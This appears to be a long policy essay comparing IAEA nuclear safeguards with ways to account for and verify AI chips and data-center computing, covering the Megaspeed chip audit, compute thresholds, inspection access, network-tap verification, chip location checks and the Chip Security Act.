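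Plutonium had gone missing at Tokai before. In May 1994, officials admitted that about 70 kilograms (154 pounds) of it had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) by the anti-nuclear group WISE. Glove boxes are sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves.

North Korea's case was nearly the reverse, because it declared a tiny amount but was under heavy suspicion. In May 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 percent of a significant quantity, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples and dated them. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated several separations over several years,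 and the waste did not match the plutonium.

The IAEA concluded that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended that decision in June.

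Chemical analysis exposed North Korea. The balance equation would not have, because a state can make its own figures add up by leaving some material out of all of them. Inspectors of AI chips would have no similar evidence, because a chip in a declared data center carries no trace of other chips its owner has hidden elsewhere.

### The count at Megaspeed

At declared sites, though, chips are much easier to account for than plutonium. They don't dissolve, stick to pipes or leave with the waste, and an H100 server holds exactly eight of them. They are like the separate items for which the IAEA expects the physical count to match the records exactly, so a missing chip means that either someone made a clerical mistake or the chip has been moved.

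The best public test so far is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of sending chips to China. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia put its imports at about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, Grunewald writes. Megaspeed had no stock before 2023 and was not supposed to have passed any chips on, so the balance is:

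0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

The missing chips make up 37 percent of those Megaspeed had imported, whereas the first alarming figure at Tokai was about 3 percent. They also outnumber the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under the licenses Washington has granted since December 2025. If all the missing chips were H100s in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Many were probably more powerful, because more than half of Megaspeed's imports were newer Blackwell chips.

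Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". One possible innocent explanation is that Megaspeed bought the chips before it had the power to run them, since 50,000 chips in H100-type servers would draw about 64 megawatts. Huang told the Senate that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes. But at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion, which is a lot of money to leave in a warehouse while newer chips come out.

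The evidence for a full count is weaker than Huang's remark suggests. Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed had resisted inspection of certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

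The count also lacks an independent inspector. At Tokai the IAEA could compare the operator's figures with its own measurements. Here the audit figures come from Nvidia, which sold the chips and would be embarrassed to have lost them. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its processors, but that firm works for Megaspeed, so it isn't independent either. An outside inspector with Nvidia's list of serial numbers could probably establish within a few weeks whether any chips are missing, if Megaspeed opened every site.

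A supplier's sales records are not enough for such a check. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes imports that continued after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At the average price, $787 million buys about 23,000 chips. Nvidia's records of its sales to Megaspeed would not include them, because they came through other companies, but customs officers recorded them at the border.

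### What a perfect count would miss

Even an honestly kept registry with an entry for every chip would start late. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world already had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 6 million of them outside the hands of the five largest owners. If a new registry left out 2 percent of those 6 million, about 116,000 would be missing from it, more than twice the number missing at Megaspeed.

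When South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct its past output of highly enriched uranium from old operating records. A count of chips would also start late, but the production records of a few manufacturers would at least establish how many exist. Hidden chips would also matter less over time, because they lose most of their value within several years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

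Resale is harder to track because Nvidia does not sell most of its data center chips directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware points out. Dell, Super Micro and others build the servers and sell them to data centers or intermediaries, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In late 2024 Nvidia reportedly had to ask Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. When a senator asked Huang about companies that rent out computing, he replied that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman).

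Small diversions are easy to hide in such a chain. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

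The IAEA uses transit matching to find gaps in the records between one holder and the next. When one site or country reports shipping material, the agency looks for the matching receipt, and it sends states the results twice a year. A similar system for chips would flag any server that left one owner's records without entering another's. Krawec's hardware inventory reports could supply the end-of-period stock figures, but governments would also have to require every reseller to report.

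Owners could also divert working chips by claiming that they had failed and been returned or scrapped. If 5 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips failed every year, 5,000 would leave the records legitimately, and an owner could hide false reports among them. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes the nuclear equivalent, overstating the amount of material discarded. The agency stops tracking material only when it has been used up, diluted beyond use or made practically impossible to recover. A chip registry could similarly keep a unit on its books until the manufacturer has received the failed chip or an inspector has watched it being shredded.

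The last gap is false identity. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number stickers between real and dummy servers, according to the investor blog waterboystocks. Nuclear inspectors have long prepared for dummy fuel assemblies, and for operators who borrow material from another site to cover a shortage during an inspection. Borrowing chips would be riskier for operators, because the same serial number would turn up in two places.

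To detect dummy chips, inspectors need to test units at random by switching on a server and reading the number stored in each chip's electronics. If 50,000 of 136,000 units were fakes, five tests would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 760 were fakes, the same chance would require about 410 tests, perhaps a week's work for a small team. Inspectors could therefore practically look for fairly small diversions if they knew what size of diversion mattered.

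### A significant quantity of compute

Eight kilograms of plutonium is a useful threshold because it is tied to one event, the making of a bomb. AI has no single comparable event, so the right threshold for chips depends on which outcome a government fears.

The closest thing in current law is the BIS limit on renting computing to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

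A large training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 H100s, 42 times the BIS limit, running for 90 days. This assumes each chip runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, performing about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

| Use | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Run one copy of a compressed trillion-parameter model | 8 H200s |
| Reach the BIS limit on renting to Chinese companies | 760 H100s |
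| Train with 10²⁶ operations in a year | 8,000 H100s |
| Train with 10²⁶ operations in three months | 32,000 H100s |

Losing 760 chips would matter little if the aim is to keep a rival state from training a leading model, but it would be a disaster if the aim is to keep terrorists from using stolen weights. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of AI chips to China between April and July 2025. At Megaspeed's average price, that is about 30,000 chips, or nearly enough for a 32,000-chip cluster in three months.

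The two training rows in the table also show that doubling the number of chips halves the time a training run takes, whereas a state that doubles its plutonium can make two bombs instead of one but cannot make the first much sooner. An agency would therefore do better to set its limit in chip-months and to inspect large owners more often. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 96,000 chip-months on H100s. An owner with 100,000 chips could finish it in 29 days, so a yearly stocktaking would come too late.

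The BIS limit counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to evade by spreading a training run across many sites. Forty-two data centers with just under 760 H100s each would together have almost enough chips for the three-month run, but they would have to be linked to train jointly. Separate experiments or a fleet of AI agents would not need linked data centers, so the limit restricts them less.

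### Why the figure keeps moving

As chips get faster, inspectors must look for smaller numbers of them. Epoch AI rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s, and roughly 330 chips of that strength reach 12 million TPP. Measuring in TPP solves this problem because the limit stays the same as chips improve.

Better algorithms are the more serious problem because they change what a given amount of TPP can do. Suppose again that they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 32,000 H100s for three months today would take about 3,600 in two years and 1,200 in three. About five months later, it would take fewer than 760, so a data center below the BIS limit could match the model. Baker therefore suggests in a footnote that regulators would ideally keep updating a compute threshold.

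The American thresholds have also changed for political reasons. The January 2025 rule on sales to close allies required buyers' certifications in advance for shipments above 253 million TPP, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. That is about 16,000 H100s, 21 times the limit that BIS chose for renting to Chinese companies less than two years later. The two rules deal with different risks, but both set the point at which officials want to look more closely. The threshold for single chips, by contrast, has risen. The case-by-case review of sales to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

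The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms in both the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less, and the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms. But the nuclear properties of plutonium limit how far better designs can reduce the amount needed, and nobody has found a similar limit for the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability.

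A treaty that fixed how many chips a government may hold without inspection would be out of date within a year or two. An agency would need the power to revise that threshold by majority vote at least once a year. Governments that lost the vote might not accept the result.

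## Whether inspectors could verify what data centers do

Inspectors could count every declared chip exactly and still not know what the chips are computing or whether the state has undeclared ones. The IAEA faced a similar problem with undeclared nuclear activities in Iraq. The powers it gained afterward are the closest thing to a model for inspecting data centers, though they do little to show what chips are computing.

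### What Iraq left out

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They went to agreed points in the buildings Iraq had declared and checked the reactor fuel against the records. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to open all its nuclear sites. Inspectors then found a secret program to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

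Better accounting would not have exposed the program, because almost all the material Iraq had declared was where it should have been. Inspectors lacked information about what else Iraq was building, and the right to go and look. The IAEA could fix part of this under its existing agreements, but says it needed new legal authority for the rest. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state signs in addition to its ordinary safeguards agreement.

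### What the Additional Protocol allows

Ordinary safeguards cover a state's nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The protocol, whose main text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the state to declare much more:

- every building on each nuclear site, with a map
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no uranium or plutonium
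- workshops that make key equipment, such as the rotor tubes of centrifuges
- uranium mines, and plans for the next ten years
- exports of listed equipment, every quarter

The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm those exports. An equivalent for AI would cover chip factories, server makers and data centers that companies have approved but not yet built.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those they routinely inspect. They must give at least 24 hours' written notice and state their reasons. If they are already on a site for a routine visit, they need to give only two hours' notice to see any other building there, or less in exceptional cases. The state's officials may accompany them but may not delay them.

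The agency cannot use this right to search at will. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At most places outside the nuclear sites, it can seek access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and it must normally let the state explain first.

The broadest power is environmental sampling. Inspectors can take air, water, soil or surface-wipe samples at any location they choose in the country, to look for particles left by nuclear work. If the state cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means, which gives an unwilling government some room to stall. The protocol also provides for sampling across whole regions, once the Board has approved the technique.

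A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. The state might cover a control panel or keep inspectors to an agreed route, but these limits must not stop them from establishing that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The IAEA must also keep what it learns confidential, and a state can reject an individual inspector.

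A less noticed clause lets the Board change the lists of equipment and activities on the advice of an expert group, and changes take effect four months later without a new round of ratification. Such a clause would suit AI hardware well.

The protocol was in force in 144 states on June 30, 2025 (IAEA 2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS 2026), so the total is now at least 146.

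### Iran without consent

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. During the second period, IAEA inspectors used complementary access to visit three places Iran had never declared (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found man-made uranium particles at each.

After February 2021, inspectors could still visit declared plants, so they knew a good deal about the uranium there. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, 2025. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms and estimated the rest. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's usual measure of 25 kilograms per bomb.

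Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that same day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on procedures for new inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November. After further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026, inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant, for three days in June.

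The agency has since had to rely on satellite images. In early 2026, commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. In September, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that more than a year earlier the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material is (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*).

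The agency knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. By November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" and still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

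Iran had breached its obligations well before the war, and the Board said so on June 12, the day before the first strikes. But Iran says it refuses access because the agency would pass secrets to the countries that bombed it, and that is a serious problem for any inspection system. A list of sites made for inspectors would also help an air force choose targets. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count on to deter AI rivals would likewise give each great power a reason to hide its data centers. A government that wants inspections may have to promise not to attack the sites a rival declares.

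### What a visitor to a data center can see

If the state consents, inspectors can count the servers, read the electricity meter, look at the cooling equipment and trace the cables to estimate how much the site could compute. They cannot see what it is computing, because the same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon without any visible change in the room.

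Training AI models and serving customers tend to load chips in different patterns, so a data center's power use offers a hint about which it is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that this would work against a government trying to disguise its activity. The study comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favors strict limits on AI development.

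They see more promise in limiting the cables that connect groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while the text sent to and from customers is tiny. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside.

The 128-chip system that LMSYS tested would need far less bandwidth to answer users' questions than to train a large model with other groups of chips. It handled about 512,000 tokens a second, counting both questions and answers. At four bytes a token, that traffic would fit through a connection of about 16 megabits a second, slower than many home connections. To train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, the chips would have to repeatedly share updates to all trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a single exchange over that connection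 would take more than five days. Working alone, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A limit on bandwidth between groups of chips would let an inspector use a cable diagram to check whether a data center could train large models, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than serving customers does. However, developers are learning to compress these exchanges and make them less often, which narrows the gap. Customers who send video also need much more bandwidth than those who send text. The limit does nothing about how people use existing models.

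### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four co-authors, divides the inspectors' job into two parts. First, inspectors confirm that declared computing obeys the rules by checking that models and their outputs came from the calculations the owner describes, and that the models have the required properties, such as having passed a safety test. Second, they confirm that no undeclared computing exists by checking that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centers did, and that the state has no hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips.

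Baker and the co-authors propose six layers of evidence for this, each of which could in principle do the whole job alone:

- **Three technical layers**: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.
- **Three human layers**: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

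The proposal is meant to force a cheating government to defeat all of the verification methods at once. It covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not affect ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

The more chips a country has, the more complete inspectors' accounts of its computing must be. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of what a cluster of 20,000 H100s did, the unexplained part equals the work of 1,000 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But 5 percent of the million or so H100 equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 is 50,000 chips. If those chips could work together, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, so the same percentage gap across a whole country could hide the training of a leading model.

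The layers also differ in how soon they would be ready. Baker and co-authors think the human layers need little preparation, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project with hundreds of staff is probably hard to hide in an open society and easier to hide in a police state. Baker and co-authors expect determined states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

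### Recording first and checking later

A working paper from MIRI shows what the technical side might look like. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which the two governments are enemies with the best hackers in the world. The inspecting government wants to catch violations, and the owner of the data center wants to keep its models and customer data secret. The system would work like this:

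1. Devices called network taps sit on the cables that carry data into and out of a group of servers. They turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. Any change in the data changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The inspecting government receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a log of what each part was.
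3. At any later time, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data center. Missing data, or data that does not match the hash, counts as a failure.
4. Separate computers in that room, which the two governments and a third party supply, repeat the calculation. The same model given the same input should produce the same output. They then check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
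5. A short verdict leaves the room if all the computers agree. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Each side relies on its own computers because it cannot prove that the other's chips work as claimed. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Their solution to a related problem, a system called CIVET, is a useful precedent. It analyzes the radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows the inspector only whether the warhead passes the test, because the readings would reveal its design.

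Random checks make the system affordable because the number needed to detect a given share of violations is the same for a small data center and a large one. If a share *p* of the recorded work breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* random pieces, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of the work is illicit, 300 checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing. If 0.1 percent is illicit, they need 3,000 checks for the same chance.

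Such checks work well against a violation that takes up a lot of computing, such as training a forbidden model, but are much weaker against rare misuse. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million were illicit, that would be 17,000 a day, and 3,000 daily checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of catching one each day. The chance would reach about two in three after a year, by which time a single harmful conversation could already have done damage.

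Several parts of the design are still difficult. Computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, so repeating a calculation exactly requires a record of details such as how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has managed this for a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Judging whether an answer broke a rule is harder still, because software would have to do it and an owner could try to fool the software. Guards and sensors would also have to ensure that no data bypassed the taps.

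A mismatch does not prove cheating, since a faulty chip can also cause one. The agreement will collapse if the inspecting government treats every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let the owner pass off cheating as a fault. Cankaya leaves negotiators to agree on a procedure for resolving mismatches, which may be as hard as the engineering.

### Finding data centers that nobody declared

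MIRI's whole design depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Hidden data centers are easier to find than hidden enrichment plants in one way and harder in another.

Large data centers are easier to find than centrifuge plants because they use far more electricity. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year takes about 5,400 units of separation work. A modern plant uses around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, for an average draw of about 30 kilowatts. The 32,000 H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in three months draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, more than a thousand times as much. They give off nearly all of that power as heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of the largest data centers, and estimates their power from the cooling units.

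Data centers are harder to find than enrichment plants because they look ordinary. An enrichment plant is suspicious wherever it turns up, whereas a country may have hundreds of legitimate data centers, and many factories use 40 megawatts. Satellite images can show a large building with a lot of cooling, but not whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Grid records would help narrow the search, but the suspected government may control them, and a site can generate its own power. If developers can train a model across many small sites, each one is easier to overlook. Scher and Thiergart think even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring for this reason.

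They therefore recommend following the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to its six layers. This seems right. The plant at Isfahan, for example, is known to exist, and the IAEA has had satellite images and tips from member states, yet it still cannot say exactly where the plant is. But tracking works only for chips registered at the start, and a government could fill a hidden site with unregistered chips from its own factories.

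A rule from nuclear safeguards would help with large sites. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to give the IAEA design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, instead of waiting until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Under a similar rule for data centers, any large unreported construction site would be a violation, without anyone having to prove what the chips inside were doing. Iran stopped applying the provision in 2021, which shows that this rule too depends on states' consent.

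### How ready the methods are

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules about computing in data centers went from "no" to "yes". The rating for detailed rules on AI weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited", because armed forces are unwilling to let rivals examine the weapons. The study made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train across scattered sites and that algorithms improve quickly. One of its schemes would place simple recording devices in each data center and repeat the calculations at a neutral data center that both sides had checked. Cankaya would keep the checking inside the owner's building, which avoids moving secrets but requires a secure room at every site.

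| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites | Chips, power, cabling | Usable now, if the state agrees |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that staff know about | Usable soon, but of uncertain value |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites | In use, but weak against small or disguised ones |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
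| Network taps and repeated calculations | What the chips computed | Separate parts under test |
| Power sensors | How much computing is unexplained | Unsolved technical problems |

Some parts of the tap system have been tested more than others. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record trading traffic in Frankfurt, though it was not guarding against a hostile state. The engineering firm Amodo Design has published a first test of wiping a machine's memory in a way that an outsider can check, and it is studying how to tap the fast cables in AI data centers. Cankaya's paper describes a first prototype of the whole system as a future step. The closest thing to a field trial of inspection so far is Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, which checked only where chips were.

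Five years is a long time for a technology that changes every few months. The estimate also assumes serious effort, so the wait will be longer if governments delay funding the work until they want a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research, but they say a state can make up for some of the missing technology by letting inspectors in more often and showing them more.

### Notice, secrets and traces

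Twenty-four hours' notice is usually short enough for nuclear inspectors because moving equipment takes time and uranium particles are hard to clean up completely. It would also be short enough for counting chips. The 2,500 servers in a cluster of 20,000 H100s weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 325 tonnes in all, and removing them overnight would be hard to hide from a satellite or a camera. But an operator can stop a training run in seconds and load a harmless program in minutes. Even the two-hour rule would give the operator far too much time, so surprise visits cannot replace continuous recording.

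Secrets are also at greater risk in a data center, because stolen weights can be used immediately, while a state that learns a centrifuge's design still needs years and a factory. Managed access can keep inspectors away from screens and storage, and the sealed room in MIRI's design would keep them from seeing the calculations. The room has to be more secure than anything the IAEA uses, because the inspecting government's computers would process its rival's models and customer data there.

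Nuclear work leaves evidence that inspectors can collect long afterward, as they did at Turquzabad and in North Korea, but a finished calculation leaves nothing comparable on a chip. The trained model survives as a file that its owner can store anywhere. If a data center's recording equipment were off for three months, 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector who arrived the next day would find the same chips in the same racks.

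AI inspectors would therefore have to create the traces themselves by installing taps before the rules take effect. Their evidence could then be better than a dust sample in one respect, because the owner must keep data that matches every hash. The inspecting government could recheck an old record years later with better software, and a cheater would have to guess in advance what that software might find.

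## Whether controls built into chips can replace seals and cameras

Inspectors stay at a site for only a few days, and someone could move what they counted after they leave. The IAEA cannot afford to keep an inspector at every plant, so it leaves seals and cameras behind. Chips could do some of this monitoring because they contain electronics that can identify them and reply to messages over a network. Nvidia introduced such a system in 2025, and Congress may soon require something similar.

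### Keeping a count valid between visits

After measuring the plutonium in a container, an IAEA inspector may thread a wire through the lid's fastening and lock the ends inside a metal cap about the size of a coin. The inside of each cap has random scratches, which the agency photographs beforehand. At the next visit an inspector replaces the seal, and staff in Vienna compare the old cap's scratches with the photograph. Anyone who opened the container and fitted a new cap would have to copy the scratches to avoid detection.

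A metal seal reveals a break only after someone collects it, so the agency also uses seals made with optical fiber. Closing one type cuts a random set of fibers in its bundle, and light passing through the rest makes a pattern an inspector can check on the spot. An electronic type sends pulses of light around a fiber loop and records the date and time whenever the loop opens.

The agency places cameras where material has to pass, such as the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools. Opening a camera's housing leaves marks, and each picture carries a digital signature that would reveal a substitution. The agency sets the interval between pictures shorter than the time needed to remove material. If a crew needs an hour to lift a fuel cask out of a pool, a picture every ten minutes will show them at work several times. Many cameras and electronic seals also send encrypted data to Vienna, including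 their battery status and any faults.

While the record from seals and cameras is unbroken, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has continuity of knowledge and does not need to measure the material again. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to recount or remeasure whatever it covered. Doing so is very difficult for spent fuel inside a welded cask, so the agency often fits these casks with two devices that work on different principles. A recount also requires access, which Iran has refused at its enrichment sites since the 2025 war.

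These devices can reveal a violation but can't prevent one. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear center, where the IAEA had been monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The agency knew almost at once. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and extracted plutonium from the rods. It tested its first bomb in 2006, nearly four years after the cut seals had given other governments warning.

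### Locating a chip by signal delay

The most developed chip equivalent checks whether a chip is still in the country that the exporter sent it to. It relies on the speed of light in optical fiber, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
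4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and stops the clock.

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers by cable there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Passing the messages through another computer adds delay, so an owner can easily make a chip seem farther away but not nearer. However, radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so an owner who built a dedicated radio link could raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

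For a server in Singapore, even that rules out China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, because Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometers away. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so only a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds would show that the chip is outside China, and ordinary network equipment can add more delay than that. The method therefore needs servers close to the chips, preferably several, so that their circles overlap in a small area.

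A slow reply does not show where a chip is, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is too coarse to tell a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia, but usually fine enough to show that neither is in China.

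A location check, like an end-use visit, cannot show who is using a chip, so a data center in Malaysia that rents its chips to a Chinese developer would always pass. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip seem to be in a permitted place, presumably by obtaining its key. Researchers have defeated many kinds of secure hardware in laboratories.

The IAEA's rule for cameras would also suit location checks. Moving servers from Malaysia to China takes at least a day or so, and a daily check would detect the move before the chips had done much work there. It is harder to tell why a chip has stopped replying, because an owner could claim that sold chips had failed. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with 5 percent failing each year, about 14 would stop replying on an average day. Someone would have to inspect in person, as inspectors do after a seal breaks.

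### Meters, licenses and tamper evidence

A meter inside a chip could count the chip's calculations and sign the total. This would show how much computing the owner had to explain, but not whether the chip was training a model or serving customers. Gaps in this record are worse than gaps in a location record, because a finished calculation leaves no trace on the chip. In one week, 20,000 H100s perform about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so an agency could tolerate an occasional lost day but not a lost month.

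An expiring license goes further than a meter because the chip would stop working unless its maker or a government issued a new code, for example every month. A one-month license would have let the roughly 16,000 chips that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025 complete about a sixth of a 10²⁶ run. But a code is only a few bytes of data, so a middleman in Singapore could collect the renewals and forward them to Shanghai. Renewal would therefore have to depend on a location check or a visit.

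The IAEA has nothing like controls built into chips. The closest nuclear parallel is the coded lock that the United States began fitting to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, so that nobody could use them without American permission. The United States owned those weapons, whereas a chip license would control a machine that somebody else had bought.

Congressman Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, favors location checks and licenses. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) describes expiring licenses and circuits that prove a chip's location by answering cryptographic challenges from trusted modules. He told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

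Tamper evidence protects all the other functions. Banks already keep encryption keys in boxes that erase them when someone breaks in, and engineers could put an AI server's meter or license circuit in a similar enclosure. Breaking in would erase the chip's keys, so the chip could not identify itself and would fail its next check.

| Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip identity with a signed reply | In use on Nvidia's two newest generations |
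| Location from signal delay | In use in Nvidia's software |
| Usage readings | In use as software that the owner runs |
| Usage meter that the owner cannot alter | Early prototypes at most |
| Tamper-sensing enclosure | In use in banking, early prototypes at most for AI servers |
| Expiring license | On paper for AI chips |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system collects readings from servers and uses signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by late 2025. Nvidia supports the signed replies only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100s and H200s already in data centers.

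On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which is free and open source. It did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

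### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks a legal requirement. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The department could choose the mechanism from a menu:

- **Audits**: periodic inspections or inventories at the approved destination.
- **Attestations**: statements by companies about where their chips are.
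- **Location signals**: a message from the chip when it comes online, which is the strictest option.

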